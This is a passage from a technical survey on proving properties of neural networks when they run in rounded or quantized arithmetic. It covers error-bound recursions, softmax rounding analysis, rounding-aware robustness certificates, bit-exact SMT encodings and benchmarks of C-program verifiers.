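The recursion inserts $\varphi(\hat a)$, so it needs no Lipschitz constant for the executed function. Inserting $\hat\varphi(a)$ instead would require one, and a step function has none. The 8-bit sigmoid table described earlier jumps from 187/256 to 190/256 at an input of 1.03125, however close the two inputs on either side are. If the inputs are 32-bit numbers, the closest pair across the jump is $2^{-23}$ apart, so a constant exists, but it is at least 98,304, compared with 1/4 for the smooth sigmoid. Also, $a$ usually isn't a machine number, so $\hat\varphi(a)$ may not even be defined.

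The same derivation works with the surrogate in place of the smooth function. $L$ is then the surrogate's steepest slope, and $\varepsilon$ is its largest distance from the executed function.

The two-neuron ReLU network of Sena and colleagues illustrates the recursion. At the input (0.749, 0.498), its exact output satisfies the limit of 2.7 with a margin of 0.045. Truncating the inputs to six fractional bits changes each by less than 1/64. The weights are whole numbers, so the multiplications add no error. The absolute weights into each neuron add up to 5 and the two output weights to 2, so the output can change by up to $2\times5/64\approx0.156$. That is more than the margin, so the property doesn't transfer, and the fixed-point network does violate it. With eight fractional bits the bound is $10/256\approx0.039$, and the property transfers. Sena and colleagues ask how coarsely a developer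 can quantize a network before its decisions become wrong, but don't pursue the question. A deviation bound gives a safe level of quantization, though perhaps not the coarsest possible one.

In a deeper network, the product $L\|W_\ell\|$ determines whether errors grow. Suppose a network has ten sigmoid layers and no arithmetic error. If the absolute weights into each neuron add up to at most 2, each layer at least halves the error from the previous layer, and the deviation stays below twice the activation error. If they add up to 8, each layer can double the error, and after ten layers the bound is 1,023 times the activation error. That bound is about 0.0001 for a 32-bit sigmoid. For the 8-bit table, whose error can reach 0.0098, it is about 10, which is useless because a sigmoid's outputs all lie between 0 and 1.

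This growth is a general weakness of worst-case analysis. *LAMP* (2026), a paper on low-precision inference in language models, notes that rounding-error bounds for deep networks grow exponentially with depth. Its method therefore controls the error at individual steps instead of bounding it for the whole network. That may improve accuracy, but a transfer argument needs the whole-network bound.

The bound on the activation error also has to hold for every input the activation can receive in the executed network. A verifier may have shown that the smooth pre-activations lie between −5 and 5, but the executed ones can lie outside this range by up to $\|W_\ell\|\delta_{\ell-1}+\rho_\ell$. If an approximation is accurate only on a fixed interval, the proof has to show at each layer that this interval contains the wider range.

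### Relative errors

El arar, Filip and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, derive a similar recursion for relative errors. To first order, the relative error of a neuron's output is

$$\kappa_\varphi\,\kappa_v\,\big(\varepsilon^W+\varepsilon^{\text{in}}\big)+\varepsilon^\varphi$$

Here $\varepsilon^{\text{in}}$ is the largest relative error among the layer's inputs, $\varepsilon^W$ is the error from computing the weighted sum, and $\varepsilon^\varphi$ is the relative error of the activation. The factor $\kappa_v$ measures cancellation and is the sum of the absolute products divided by the absolute value of their sum. For $0.9-0.8$ it is $1.7/0.1=17$, so a 1 per cent error in each term can become a 17 per cent error in the result. The factor $\kappa_\varphi=|v\,\varphi'(v)/\varphi(v)|$ measures how much the activation magnifies a small relative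 error in its input. It never exceeds 1 for ReLU or tanh, but for GELU it is about 25 at an input of −5.

El arar and colleagues use these factors to save computing time. Their algorithm first computes a layer in low precision, estimates the factors and then recomputes only the most sensitive neurons in higher precision. The analysis applies to one input, and the factors change from input to input. Over a region of inputs, some weighted sum will often pass through zero, where $\kappa_v$ is infinite. The recursion for absolute errors avoids this problem, so it is usually the better choice for a verification claim.

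### How to find the activation error

The activation error $\varepsilon$ is easy to determine for coarse number formats, because a function with one input has only finitely many cases. An 8-bit sigmoid table has 256 codes, each standing for an interval of pre-activations. On each interval the table is constant and the sigmoid increases, so the largest error occurs at one end, and 512 comparisons are enough. At the two unbounded ends, the sigmoid's limits 0 and 1 replace the missing values. This gives the maximum error of about 0.0092 mentioned earlier. GELU isn't monotonic, so the test also has to check its minimum, near −0.75.

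A function of one 16-bit input has at most 65,536 cases, which a computer can check in moments. A function of one 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion. Checking them all at ten million comparisons per second takes about seven minutes, so a developer can repeat the test after each library update. At the same rate, checking a function of two 32-bit inputs would take more than 58,000 years.

Such a test is a proof only for the kernel and hardware on which it runs. The reference values are also approximate, so the developer has to compute them in higher precision with a known error and add this error to the test's result. A kernel that computes the exponential in two ways, such as FlashAttention-4, needs a test of both.

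The alternative is an analytic bound. Suppose a library computes the 32-bit sigmoid as $1/(1+e^{-x})$ with an exponential that is accurate to one ulp, and let $u=2^{-24}$. The exponential then has a relative error of at most $2u$. It makes up a fraction $1-\sigma(x)$ of the sum $1+e^{-x}$, so it contributes at most $2u(1-\sigma)$ to the relative error of the sum. The addition and the division contribute at most $u$ each. Multiplying the total by $\sigma$ gives the absolute error, apart from products of rounding errors:

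$$\sigma\big[2(1-\sigma)+2\big]u=(4\sigma-2\sigma^2)\,u\le2u\approx1.2\times10^{-7}$$

Software can automate such derivations. *A Framework for Semi-Automatic Precision and Accuracy Analysis* (2020) presents a tool that tracks rounding errors through whole networks, including tanh and exp. For a small controller network with two tanh layers, it found an absolute error bound in a fraction of a second. The paper also argues that activation functions turn absolute input errors into relative output errors. This is true of exp, since adding $d$ to the input multiplies the output by $e^d$, and the sigmoid behaves similarly. It is not true of tanh near zero, where a small absolute error in the input can be larger than the output.

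An analytic bound can also cover implementations that nobody has inspected. In one step of their representation theorem, Park and colleagues assume only that the executed sigmoid is within 10 ulps of the smooth one. Even in a format as coarse as bfloat16, every such sigmoid returns at most 9/16 at 0 and at least 11/16 at 1.5. A proof that relies only on these two facts holds for every library whose sigmoid meets the error bound.

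### An error bound for softmax

Softmax takes a vector of scores, so the recursion needs a different constant for it. In *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019) calculate that the absolute values of the partial derivatives of each output $p$ with respect to the scores add up to $2p(1-p)$. They only need this sum to be at most 1, but it is at most 1/2 because $p(1-p)$ is at most 1/4. If every score is off by up to $\delta$, each softmax output therefore changes by at most $\delta/2$.

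The approximate exponentials add a second error. Write $w_i$ for the exact exponentials and suppose each computed one is $w_i(1+\theta_i)$ with $|\theta_i|\le e<1$. The computed sum then lies between $(1-e)$ and $(1+e)$ times the exact sum, so the computed output $\hat p_i$ satisfies

$$\frac{1-e}{1+e}\;\le\;\frac{\hat p_i}{p_i}\;\le\;\frac{1+e}{1-e}$$

The upper limit exceeds 1 by $2e/(1-e)$, and the lower limit falls short of 1 by $2e/(1+e)$, which is less. Each output therefore has a relative error of at most

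$$\frac{2e}{1-e}$$

before errors of summation and division. An output comes close to this limit if its own exponential is too large by the full amount, all the others are too small by the full amount, and its exact value is close to 0. The absolute error is at most about $e/2$, which occurs for outputs near 1/2.

For the cubic polynomial in FlashAttention-4, $e$ is about $8.8\times10^{-5}$ before rounding to bfloat16, if the measured maximum is the true one. The relative error of a softmax weight is then at most about $1.8\times10^{-4}$. After rounding, $e$ is about 0.0039 and this bound rises to 0.0078. The derivation doesn't require all exponentials to come from the same approximation, so it also covers rows in which this kernel mixes the polynomial with the hardware unit.

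Blanchard and colleagues include the errors of summation and division. For $n$ scores and the usual formula, which subtracts the largest score first, they find a relative error of at most

$$\big(n+2+2(x_{\max}-x_{\min})\big)\,u$$

apart from terms of order $u^2$, which a strict proof would have to keep. The $n$ comes mostly from the sum. The range of the scores appears because the subtraction rounds, and an error in an exponent becomes a relative error in the exponential. They assume an exponential with a relative error of at most $u$, so a less accurate one increases the bound. For 10,000 scores within a range of 20, the bound in 32-bit arithmetic is about $6\times10^{-4}$, more than three times the contribution of the cubic polynomial. For half precision the bound says nothing once $n$ reaches about 2,000. Blanchard and colleagues consider the $n$ pessimistic, since under a probabilistic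 model of rounding a small multiple of $\sqrt n$ replaces it with high probability. A verification claim covers every input, however, so it can't rely on a bound that holds only with high probability.

Rounding error also depends on which formula the code uses. Some libraries avoid the division in softmax by computing $\exp(x_j-\log\sum_i e^{x_i})$, as SciPy 1.3.1 did. The two formulas are equal in exact arithmetic, but Blanchard and colleagues derive a larger error bound for the version without division, and it was typically less accurate in their tests on 2,500 score vectors from a digit classifier.

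### Eight sigmoid neurons

A small example shows when the two routes give different answers. A network outputs a weighted sum of eight sigmoid neurons, with each weight either 1 or −1. The surrogate stays within 0.01 of the sigmoid, and a solver has proven the property for the surrogate network with a slack of 0.1. To isolate the effect of the activations, assume the device computes the pre-activations and the final sum exactly.

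Each neuron can change the output by at most its own activation error, so the recursion reduces to multiplying this error by eight:

| Network | Route | Error per neuron | Deviation bound | Does the property transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | From the surrogate | 0.01 | 0.08 | Yes |
| 32-bit library | Through the smooth network | 0.01 + 0.00000012 | 0.080001 | Yes |
| 8-bit table | Through the smooth network | 0.01 + 0.0098 | 0.158 | Not proven |
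| 8-bit table | Directly from a surrogate through its entries | 0.0078 | 0.0625 | Yes, if this surrogate also has a slack of 0.1 |

The 32-bit library adds only about 0.000001 to the deviation. Rounding in the final sum, which the example leaves out, would add at most 0.000004. With the 8-bit table, the bound exceeds the slack, so this argument can't rule out a violation of the property, though the network may still satisfy it.

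The last row uses a different surrogate, which connects neighbouring table entries with straight lines. The table returns the nearest entry for any pre-activation, so it differs from the line by at most half the step between two entries. The largest step is 4/256, so the error is at most 2/256, or about 0.0078, per neuron and 0.0625 across eight neurons. Beyond the ends of the table, the surrogate is constant and matches the table exactly.

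The solver has to prove the property again for the new surrogate, and this can take longer. About 18 segments of equal width are enough to stay within 0.01 of the sigmoid between −8 and 8, while a surrogate through the table's entries can need up to 185. A finer version of the first surrogate may be the better compromise. With 34 segments, its error falls below 0.0027 and the bound through the smooth network falls below 0.1. If the solver can still prove the property with a slack of 0.1, the property transfers without a surrogate built for this table.

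A finer surrogate can't remove the table's own error, though. Even with a perfect surrogate, the deviation through the smooth network is up to 0.0098 times the sum of the absolute output weights. With a slack of 0.1, this sum can be at most 10.2, compared with 12.8 on the direct route. The limit is about 5.5 for i-GELU, which has an error of 0.018, and more than 800,000 for the 32-bit sigmoid. BERT-Base has 3,072 GELU neurons in each of its wide layers, so this kind of argument would probably fail for most coarse activations in large networks unless the slack is large or the weights are small.

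### Murray's certificate for 32-bit networks

The example assumes exact sums, but real networks round them. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) bounds the resulting error for whole ReLU networks and includes that bound in a robustness certificate.

The certificate comes from a fast family of methods that use a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. If the correct class leads by 1.0 at some image, and a change of size $r$ can reduce this lead by at most $2r$, then a change of size 0.3 leaves a lead of at least 0.4 and cannot alter the predicted class. Such a constant usually overestimates the network's sensitivity, so one might hope that this overestimate also covers rounding errors.

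Murray shows that it doesn't. He tested a formally verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which computes its own bounds in exact arithmetic but assumes that the network does too. For three ordinary networks trained on digits, clothing images and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, he searched for false certificates. These are certified images for which the executed network assigns a different class to another image within the certified distance. He stopped after finding 30 for each network. The table compares the distances with the radii for which developers would normally certify these networks:

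| Arithmetic | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|
| 16-bit (half precision) | $4\times10^{-4}$ to $9\times10^{-3}$ |
| 32-bit | $4\times10^{-8}$ to $2\times10^{-6}$ |
| 64-bit | $10^{-16}$ to $5\times10^{-15}$ |
| Normal certification radii, for comparison | 0.141 to 0.3 |

At 32 bits, the false certificates involve changes far too small to matter in practice. Murray found no false certificates for these networks in a second search, which used the normal radii and ordinary 8-bit images, but the search was incomplete, so some may exist. At 16 bits, the false certificates' radii are thousands of times larger than at 32 bits, though still well below the normal ones.

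The result depends on the weights. Murray also shows that someone who controls a model's weights can greatly increase its rounding errors while barely changing its accuracy or real-arithmetic certificates. The verified certifier then issues false certificates for ordinary test images at normal radii.

Murray's certificate therefore subtracts a bound on the network's rounding errors. If $\hat m(x)$ is the lead of the correct class over another class in the executed network, $K$ the Lipschitz constant of this lead in exact arithmetic and $r$ the radius, the certificate requires for every other class

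$$\hat m(x)-K\,r-\big(E_{\text{centre}}+E_{\text{ball}}\big)>0$$

The argument needs two error terms because it goes from the executed network to the exact one and back. $E_{\text{centre}}$ bounds the difference between the executed and exact leads at the original image. The Lipschitz constant then bounds how much the exact lead can fall within the radius, and $E_{\text{ball}}$ bounds the difference between the two leads at any image within the radius. As in the layer recursion, the Lipschitz constant applies only to the exact function.

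The error terms come from a recursion of the same form, measured in Euclidean distance. Each layer multiplies the incoming deviation by slightly more than the maximum factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, and adds a rounding error proportional to the size of the activations. Before using the bound for a layer, the method checks that none of the layer's sums can overflow. The bound for a weighted sum holds for any order of additions, which gives practical soundness for many deployment environments at once, but not all. TensorFlow, for example, replaces very small 32-bit results with zero. An appendix extends the bound to such systems, but Murray hasn't yet checked that extension in Rocq, the proof assistant used to verify the main theory.

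The additional condition means that fewer test inputs get a certificate:

| Data | Radius | Certified in exact arithmetic | Certified with 32-bit rounding | With rounding and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS-1024 (particle physics) | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
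| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters) | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The CIFAR-10 network loses 27 percentage points, but the EMNIST-ByClass network, which has the same hidden layers, loses only about one. Murray attributes the difference to the task. The rounding bound grows with the size of the input, while the amount the certificate already subtracts for input changes grows with the radius. CIFAR-10 inputs are about 207 times as large as the radius, and EMNIST-ByClass inputs are only 35 times as large.

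The last column uses measurements taken before deployment. The developer runs the network on the same input in 64-bit arithmetic, where rounding errors are tiny, and compares the results. The measured deviation replaces much of the worst-case bound at the original image. Measurement can't cover every other image within the radius, but the measured size of the activations tightens the bound for those too.

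Certification takes at most 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop. The method also has to bound how far each weight matrix can stretch a vector, which is done once per network and takes between 5 seconds and about 3 minutes. Tobler and colleagues' exact arithmetic needed tens of hours for the CIFAR-10 network. Accounting for rounding doesn't reduce the number of certified inputs at 64 bits, but the method can't certify any inputs at 16 bits.

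Murray also compared the method with GPUPoly, part of the verifier ERAN, which accounts for rounding too. GPUPoly's 32-bit version certified almost nothing on four of five image networks, so he used a modified version that undercounts the 32-bit rounding, which favours ERAN. The modified version kept 99.6 per cent of its exact-arithmetic results on MNIST but between 1.3 and 70 per cent on the other four networks. The new method kept at least 98.3 per cent on four networks and 76.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, counting only inputs that the network also classifies correctly. These figures come from the new method's developer. His Python certifier, unlike the theory behind it, isn't formally verified, but it rejected every false certificate from his own searches, including those for the manipulated models.

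### What smooth activations would add

None of these certificates applies to a network with sigmoid, tanh or GELU. Murray assumes that the device computes each activation without rounding, which is true of ReLU but not of smooth functions. He expects rounding in the activations to add one more term to the bound and points to the analysis by El arar and colleagues as a way to derive that term.

This term is the activation error $\varepsilon$ in the layer recursion. An error of $\varepsilon$ in each of $m$ neurons adds up to at most $\varepsilon\sqrt m$ in Euclidean distance. For 512 neurons with a 32-bit sigmoid, that is about $2.7\times10^{-6}$ per layer. With the 8-bit table it is about 0.22, so after a few layers the error bound would probably be too large to certify much.

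The sigmoid also violates another of Murray's assumptions, that an activation returns 0 for an input of 0. The method uses this to bound the size of the activations. Sigmoid outputs never exceed 1, so they are bounded anyway, but the proof would need adapting. Softmax also falls outside the theory because each output depends on more than one input. A verifier can usually omit softmax when it is only the last step of a classifier, since exact softmax keeps the scores in the same order. It can't omit softmax in attention layers, where the bound would need to include the softmax errors derived above.

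### When the executed function must be the target

If a network has accurate 32-bit activations, moderate weights and a reasonable slack, it is usually better to prove the property for the surrogate or the smooth network and then transfer it to the executed function, because the result doesn't depend on one particular library or device.

With coarse activations, the deviation bound may exceed the slack. A developer can first try to tighten the bound, for example with a finer surrogate or with a smaller Lipschitz constant for neurons whose inputs stay in a flat part of the curve. The sigmoid's slope is at most 0.018 for inputs above 4, compared with 0.25 at zero. If the bound is still too large, the remaining option is to verify the network with the actual table or polynomial, so that the approximation error is part of the verified function and no longer counts as a deviation.

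Some properties leave no margin for error, such as a sigmoid staying below 1 for every input, softmax weights adding up to exactly 1, or equal scores receiving exactly equal weights. A proof of such a property does not carry over if the executed function can deviate even slightly from the surrogate, so only an analysis of the executed function can show whether the property holds on the device.

The proof must also target the executed function if nobody can bound that function's distance from the smooth one on every input it may receive, as with a table whose error keeps growing outside its fitted range. For a model from an untrusted source, the user has to compute the deviation bound from the actual weights. If the bound exceeds the slack, the user has to verify the network as executed or reject the model.

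## Verifying the executed function directly

If a deviation bound is too large, a verifier can analyse the executed arithmetic directly. A quantized network uses integer operations, which a logical formula can reproduce bit by bit. For a floating-point network, the verifier has to analyse the program code, including the math library. Both methods avoid the transfer argument, but so far they work only on small networks.

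### A quantized layer as a formula

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver searches for values that make a logical formula true. In bit-vector logic, these values are fixed-length rows of bits, and the solver adds, multiplies and shifts them as a processor would. In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) used this logic to verify quantized networks with their exact rounding.

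Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, define each neuron in three steps:

$$s=\sum_j w_jx_j+b,\qquad t=\left\lfloor \frac{s}{2^m}\right\rfloor,\qquad y=\max\big(0,\min(2^N-1,\,t)\big)$$

All the quantities are integers. The division by $2^m$ is a bit shift that returns the sum to the scale of the codes, and the last step is a ReLU with an upper limit. For example, with weights 13 and −6, a bias of 20, $m=3$ and $N=6$, the inputs 40 and 25 give $s=390$. Dividing by 8 gives 48.75, which rounds down to 48. This is below the limit of 63, so the output is 48.

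The formula contains these equations for every neuron, the condition on the inputs, and the negation of the property. Any solution gives an input that violates the property on the device. If the solver proves there is no solution, the property holds for every allowed input.

Each variable needs enough bits to prevent an overflow that wouldn't happen on the device. A sum of $n$ products of $k$-bit numbers needs up to $2k+\log_2 n+1$ bits, which is 23 for 6-bit numbers and 784 inputs. Henzinger and colleagues first compute an interval for each sum and allocate only the bits it requires. For example, a sum between −3,000 and 5,000 fits in 14 bits. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) uses a similar encoding and found that negative numbers slowed its solver considerably. It therefore adds up the products with positive and negative weights separately, which would give 520 and 150 in the example.

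The formula can represent a 256-entry activation table as an array of constants, so that the activation becomes $y=T[t]$. The solver then works with the integers that the device stores, and the proof doesn't depend on how closely the table matches the smooth sigmoid. A ReLU needs only one if-then-else, while a table can have up to 256 cases, but many of them are easy to merge or rule out. The sigmoid table described earlier, with an input step of 1/16, returns the code for 0 at its 29 lowest inputs and the code for 255/256 at its 45 highest, so two comparisons cover 74 entries. If an interval analysis shows that the input code always lies between −8 and 8, only 17 entries remain.

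Softmax is harder to encode because, even if the exponentials come from a table, the formula also requires summing them and dividing each by the total, which changes with the input.

### Why exact verification scales worse

In a real-valued ReLU network, fixing which neurons are on leaves a set of linear inequalities. Rounding replaces each sloped piece with a series of steps. The neuron above has three linear pieces in real arithmetic, but 64 possible outputs after rounding. Linear programming is of little use on these step functions, so solvers generally translate every addition and multiplication into a formula about single bits.

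Henzinger and colleagues also prove that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, whereas verifying real-valued ReLU networks is NP-complete. Most researchers believe that PSPACE-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones, though nobody has proven it. The hardness proof turns logical statements containing "for every" and "there is" into networks. One such statement is that for every bit $a$ there is a bit $b$ different from $a$. The two-bit number 01 lists the possible values of $a$, and the network's input is a two-bit number giving a choice of $b$ for each. The statement is true because 10 differs from 01 in both places. With 30 "for every" variables, each number needs $2^{30}$ bits, more than a billion.

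The description of such a network is short only because it gives the width as a number instead of writing out all the bits. Practical networks use fixed widths such as 8 bits. With a fixed width, running the network once is enough to check a proposed violation, so finding one is in NP, as it is for real-valued ReLU networks. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about 8-bit networks, which are probably slow to verify mainly because of the staircases.

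### Results from 2020

Giacobbe and colleagues found that quantizing a real-valued network can destroy its robustness or make it robust when it wasn't before. Adding bits doesn't reliably improve robustness, so a proof that an 8-bit version is robust doesn't guarantee that a 6-bit or 10-bit version is.

Henzinger and colleagues tested their improvements on a 6-bit digit classifier with layers of 64, 32 and 10 neurons and 52,650 parameters. They compared them with the earlier encoding by Giacobbe and colleagues, combined with two different solvers for the single-bit formulas. The table shows the share of robustness claims that each method settled:

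| Largest change per pixel | Earlier encoding, Lingeling | Earlier encoding, CaDiCaL | New encoding, CaDiCaL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.6% | 92.9% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 20.2% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 0% | 2.1% | 74.0% |
| 4 | 0% | 1.0% | 55.7% |
| Median time when settled | 8,803 s | 2,798 s | 5 s |

The reported speedup is up to three orders of magnitude. When both methods use CaDiCaL, their median times differ by a factor of about 560, so part of the speedup comes from the change of solver. This ratio is rough because each median covers only the claims that its method settled.

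Most of the gain came from removing branches of the activation that no allowed input can reach. Without this step, the method settled 88 claims instead of 318. Using fewer bits added only three claims, and removing repeated multiplications added two. An activation table has many more branches than a clamp, so the same step would probably matter even more for a quantized sigmoid.

This network has 106 neurons. According to Manino and colleagues, real-valued verifiers can prove robustness for some networks with more than a million.

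### Tables that speed up the verifier

Sena and colleagues verified quantized networks with sigmoid and tanh by analysing C code. Their tool replaces each smooth activation with a lookup table, even if the device has no such table, because the verifier handles a table much faster than an exponential.

They choose its size from the steepest slope $\lambda$ of the activation. If $N$ samples divide an interval of length $L$ evenly, neighbouring samples are $L/(N-1)$ apart, so moving an input to a neighbouring sample changes the output by at most $\lambda L/(N-1)$. To keep this error within $\varepsilon$, the table needs

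$$N\ge1+\frac{L\lambda}{\varepsilon}$$

For the sigmoid between −20 and 20, with $\lambda=1/4$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this gives 1,001 samples. A table that always rounds to the nearest sample needs only 501, because rounding then moves an input by at most half the spacing.

For their experiments, Sena and colleagues used tables from −6 to 6 with steps of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. They tested a tanh network with seven hidden neurons, which classifies iris flowers, and a sigmoid network with 14, which recognizes vowels in images of 5 by 5 pixels. Each network ran in fixed-point formats of 8, 16 and 32 bits, for a total of 156 verification runs:

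| Step of the table | Proven safe | Violation found | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93 | 63 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 94 | 62 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 90 | 0 | 66 |

Refining the step from 0.1 to 0.01 changed one verdict on the vowel network from a violation to a proof. With a step of 0.001, the verifier ran out of memory on every case where it had found a violation and on four it had proven safe.

Sena and colleagues chose the table's step of 0.01 and confirmed the violations they found by running them through an implementation without tables. This catches false alarms, but no such test can confirm the 94 proofs, because a network can be safe with the table and still be unsafe with the activation code on the device.

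A finer step doesn't always reduce the maximum error either. Outside the range from −6 to 6, these tables return exactly 0 or 1 for the sigmoid, which is wrong by 0.0025 just beyond the ends. With a step of 0.01, rounding to the nearest sample causes an error of at most 0.00125, so the maximum error comes from the cut-off and stays the same even with ten times as many entries.

*QNNVerifier* (Song, Manino and colleagues, 2021) implements the method as an open-source tool. It converts a model to C, lets the user add assumptions about the inputs and an assertion about the outputs, computes intervals for the neurons, and passes the program to ESBMC, a verifier for C code. The tool includes sigmoid and tanh tables with an error of at most 0.002, and users can add their own.

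Users can therefore interpret the result in two ways:

- If the device uses a different table or a polynomial, the verifier's table is a surrogate. The result then needs a transfer argument, which starts from a bound on the distance between this table and the executed function.
- If the user supplies the table that the device uses, with the same rounding of inputs and the same limits at both ends, the table is the deployed function. Its error relative to the sigmoid then doesn't matter for the proof.

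An error of 0.002 can be large for a fixed-point network. Sena and colleagues recommend keeping the error much smaller than the step of the number format, but 0.002 is about half a step with eight fractional bits (where a step is about 0.0039) and about 131 steps with 16.

Their experiments also extend the finding by Giacobbe and colleagues to a smooth activation. For one region of iris measurements, the verifier proved the tanh network safe with 6 bits, 8 bits, and 12 bits or more, but found violations with 7 bits and with 9 to 11. For another region it found violations at every width from 8 to 31 bits but none at 32. Sena and colleagues suggest that these properties hold or fail by a very small margin, so any small change in the implementation can reverse the verdict.

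At 6 bits, the verifier proved every iris property. This format has no fractional bits, so inputs between 0 and 1 lose nearly all their information. The proofs therefore don't show that the network is useful, because a network that ignores its inputs is also robust.

On ReLU networks, the method was competitive with real-valued tools. It verified one property for all 45 networks in an aircraft collision avoidance benchmark, while Marabou timed out on 13. But existing tools timed out least often on this property, and the 32-bit format had only four fractional bits, so the result doesn't show that exact verification generally scales this well.

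### Floating-point networks as C programs

To verify a floating-point network, a verifier must model the rounding of each operation. Manino and colleagues tested whether general-purpose verifiers for C programs can do this. Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, contains 912 programs, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each program comes with a property to check, which holds for 450 programs and fails for 462.

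For functions with one 32-bit input, the researchers established the right answer by testing every input. They built many of the larger programs so that the answer follows from the construction. The exceptions are 331 programs based on networks from VNN-COMP. For the safe ones, the researchers rely on proofs about the real-valued network, which may not hold for the C code. For the unsafe ones, they ran the known counterexamples on the C code, and 206 of 208 properties still failed. Rounding rarely made these violations disappear, but the test doesn't measure how often rounding creates new ones.

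The 57 properties of activation functions include bounds, symmetry and monotonicity for ten functions, among them the sigmoid, tanh and GELU. Because of rounding, only 44 hold in 32-bit arithmetic. One that fails is the monotonicity of SoftSign, the example from the introduction. The program takes two arbitrary numbers, excludes infinities and invalid values, and asserts that the larger input never has the smaller output. An exhaustive test needs about 4.3 billion comparisons, although there are about $2^{64}$ pairs of inputs. It only has to compare neighbouring numbers, because a function that never decreases from one number to the next never decreases at all.

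Eight verifiers had 15 minutes of processor time for each program. Manino and colleagues then repeated the test with the source code of musl or CORE-MATH added to the programs, so that the verifiers could analyse functions such as expf and tanhf instead of guessing what they return. Each entry gives the number of correct verdicts, followed by the number of incorrect ones:

| Verifier | Without library code | With musl | With CORE-MATH |
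|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 / 121 | 354 / 25 | 375 / 69 |
| ESBMC | 162 / 0 | 147 / 3 | 131 / 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 / 82 | 123 / 5 | 112 / 24 |
| PeSCo | 49 / 10 | 46 / 45 | 48 / 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 / 0 | 46 / 17 | 39 / 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 / 12 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 2LS | 14 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| All eight | 793 / 225 | 716 / 95 | 718 / 103 |

Without library code, the verifiers were right in 11 per cent of cases on average and wrong in 3 per cent. In the remaining 86 per cent they ran out of time or memory, or rejected the program.

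Most of the wrong verdicts were false alarms. CBMC, for example, often assumes that a math function can return any number, or any number in a plausible range, and then reports a violation that no real library could produce. A false alarm wastes time, but it doesn't result in an unsafe network being declared safe. PeSCo did declare unsafe networks safe in ten cases, but all ten networks used only ReLU, so the math library didn't cause those errors.

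Adding the library code cut wrong verdicts by more than half, mainly because CBMC and Pinaka raised fewer false alarms, but it also reduced correct verdicts. UAutomizer and DIVINE rejected every program with added code, and ESBMC solved fewer programs, probably because it had more code to analyse. PeSCo's false proofs rose from 10 to 27 with musl. Some verifiers did better with musl than with CORE-MATH, perhaps because CORE-MATH's functions often compute in double precision before rounding to 32 bits.

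A verdict counted as wrong for musl could still be right about musl's code, because the expected answers assume correctly rounded math functions and several of musl's aren't. This doesn't explain ESBMC's three errors; Manino and colleagues ran its counterexamples, and none violated the property.

Results for smooth activations are poor beyond single functions. The benchmark has 14 softmax properties, for layers with two to ten inputs, but no complete network with GELU, sigmoid or softmax. Its only complete networks without ReLU are small recurrent ones with tanh or SoftSign, which account for 80 programs. ESBMC solved none of these, and CBMC returned 36 correct and 24 incorrect verdicts, only slightly better than guessing.

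Newer versions of ESBMC haven't improved steadily. The 2025 version solved 231 of the 912 programs, up from 162 the year before, but declared ten unsafe programs safe. The 2026 version made no mistakes but solved only 114. All five researchers work on ESBMC, so they had little reason to present it in a bad light.

### Quantization that comes with a guarantee

Another option is to choose the arithmetic so that the code comes with a guarantee. In *Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks*, Lohar and colleagues (2023) start from a trained network and a limit on the output error, then solve an optimization problem to choose the number of bits for different parts of the network. Their method uses as few bits as it can while ruling out overflow and keeping a proven bound on the rounding error below the limit.

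Different layers need different precision because later weights can amplify early errors. If the rest of the network can multiply a layer's error by eight, that layer needs three more fractional bits than the output to keep its effect on the result the same size. The finished code's output stays within a known bound of the real-valued network's output, so any property that the real-valued network satisfies by a margin larger than this bound also holds for the code. If the activation is smooth, the bound must also include the error from the table or polynomial that replaces it.

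In *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) guarantee the predicted class instead. They compute an upper limit on the quantized network's confidence when its predicted class differs from the floating-point network's. If its confidence on an input is above this limit, both networks must predict the same class, and the system returns it. Otherwise, the system repeats the computation with more bits and, if necessary, with the floating-point network itself.

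The compute saved depends on how often the system needs the slower floating-point network. Suppose the quantized network uses a quarter as much compute as the floating-point one and settles 90 per cent of inputs. The average compute per input is then $0.25+0.1\times1=0.35$ of the original. The system is guaranteed only to agree with the floating-point network, so it also repeats that network's mistakes.

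### What must stay fixed

A proof about an executed function is valid only as long as that function stays the same, and keeping the same source code doesn't ensure that. Manino and colleagues point out that the C99 standard leaves the accuracy of floating-point operations and math functions to the implementation, so two compilers can turn the same C file into different functions. The user therefore has to record the compiler and its settings along with the code.

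| What changes | Effect on the proof | When a new proof is unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the math library | Invalid if any output changes that the network can use | The old and new functions agree on every possible input |
| Activation table | Invalid if an entry changes that the network can reach | The reachable entries are identical |
| Kernel, compiler or flags | Invalid if the new code rounds differently, for example through fused multiply-adds | Every operation still returns the same bits |
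| Order of additions | Invalid in floating point if a result can change | The sums use integers and cannot overflow |
| Weights, scales or zero points | Invalid in general | The changed values cannot affect the property |

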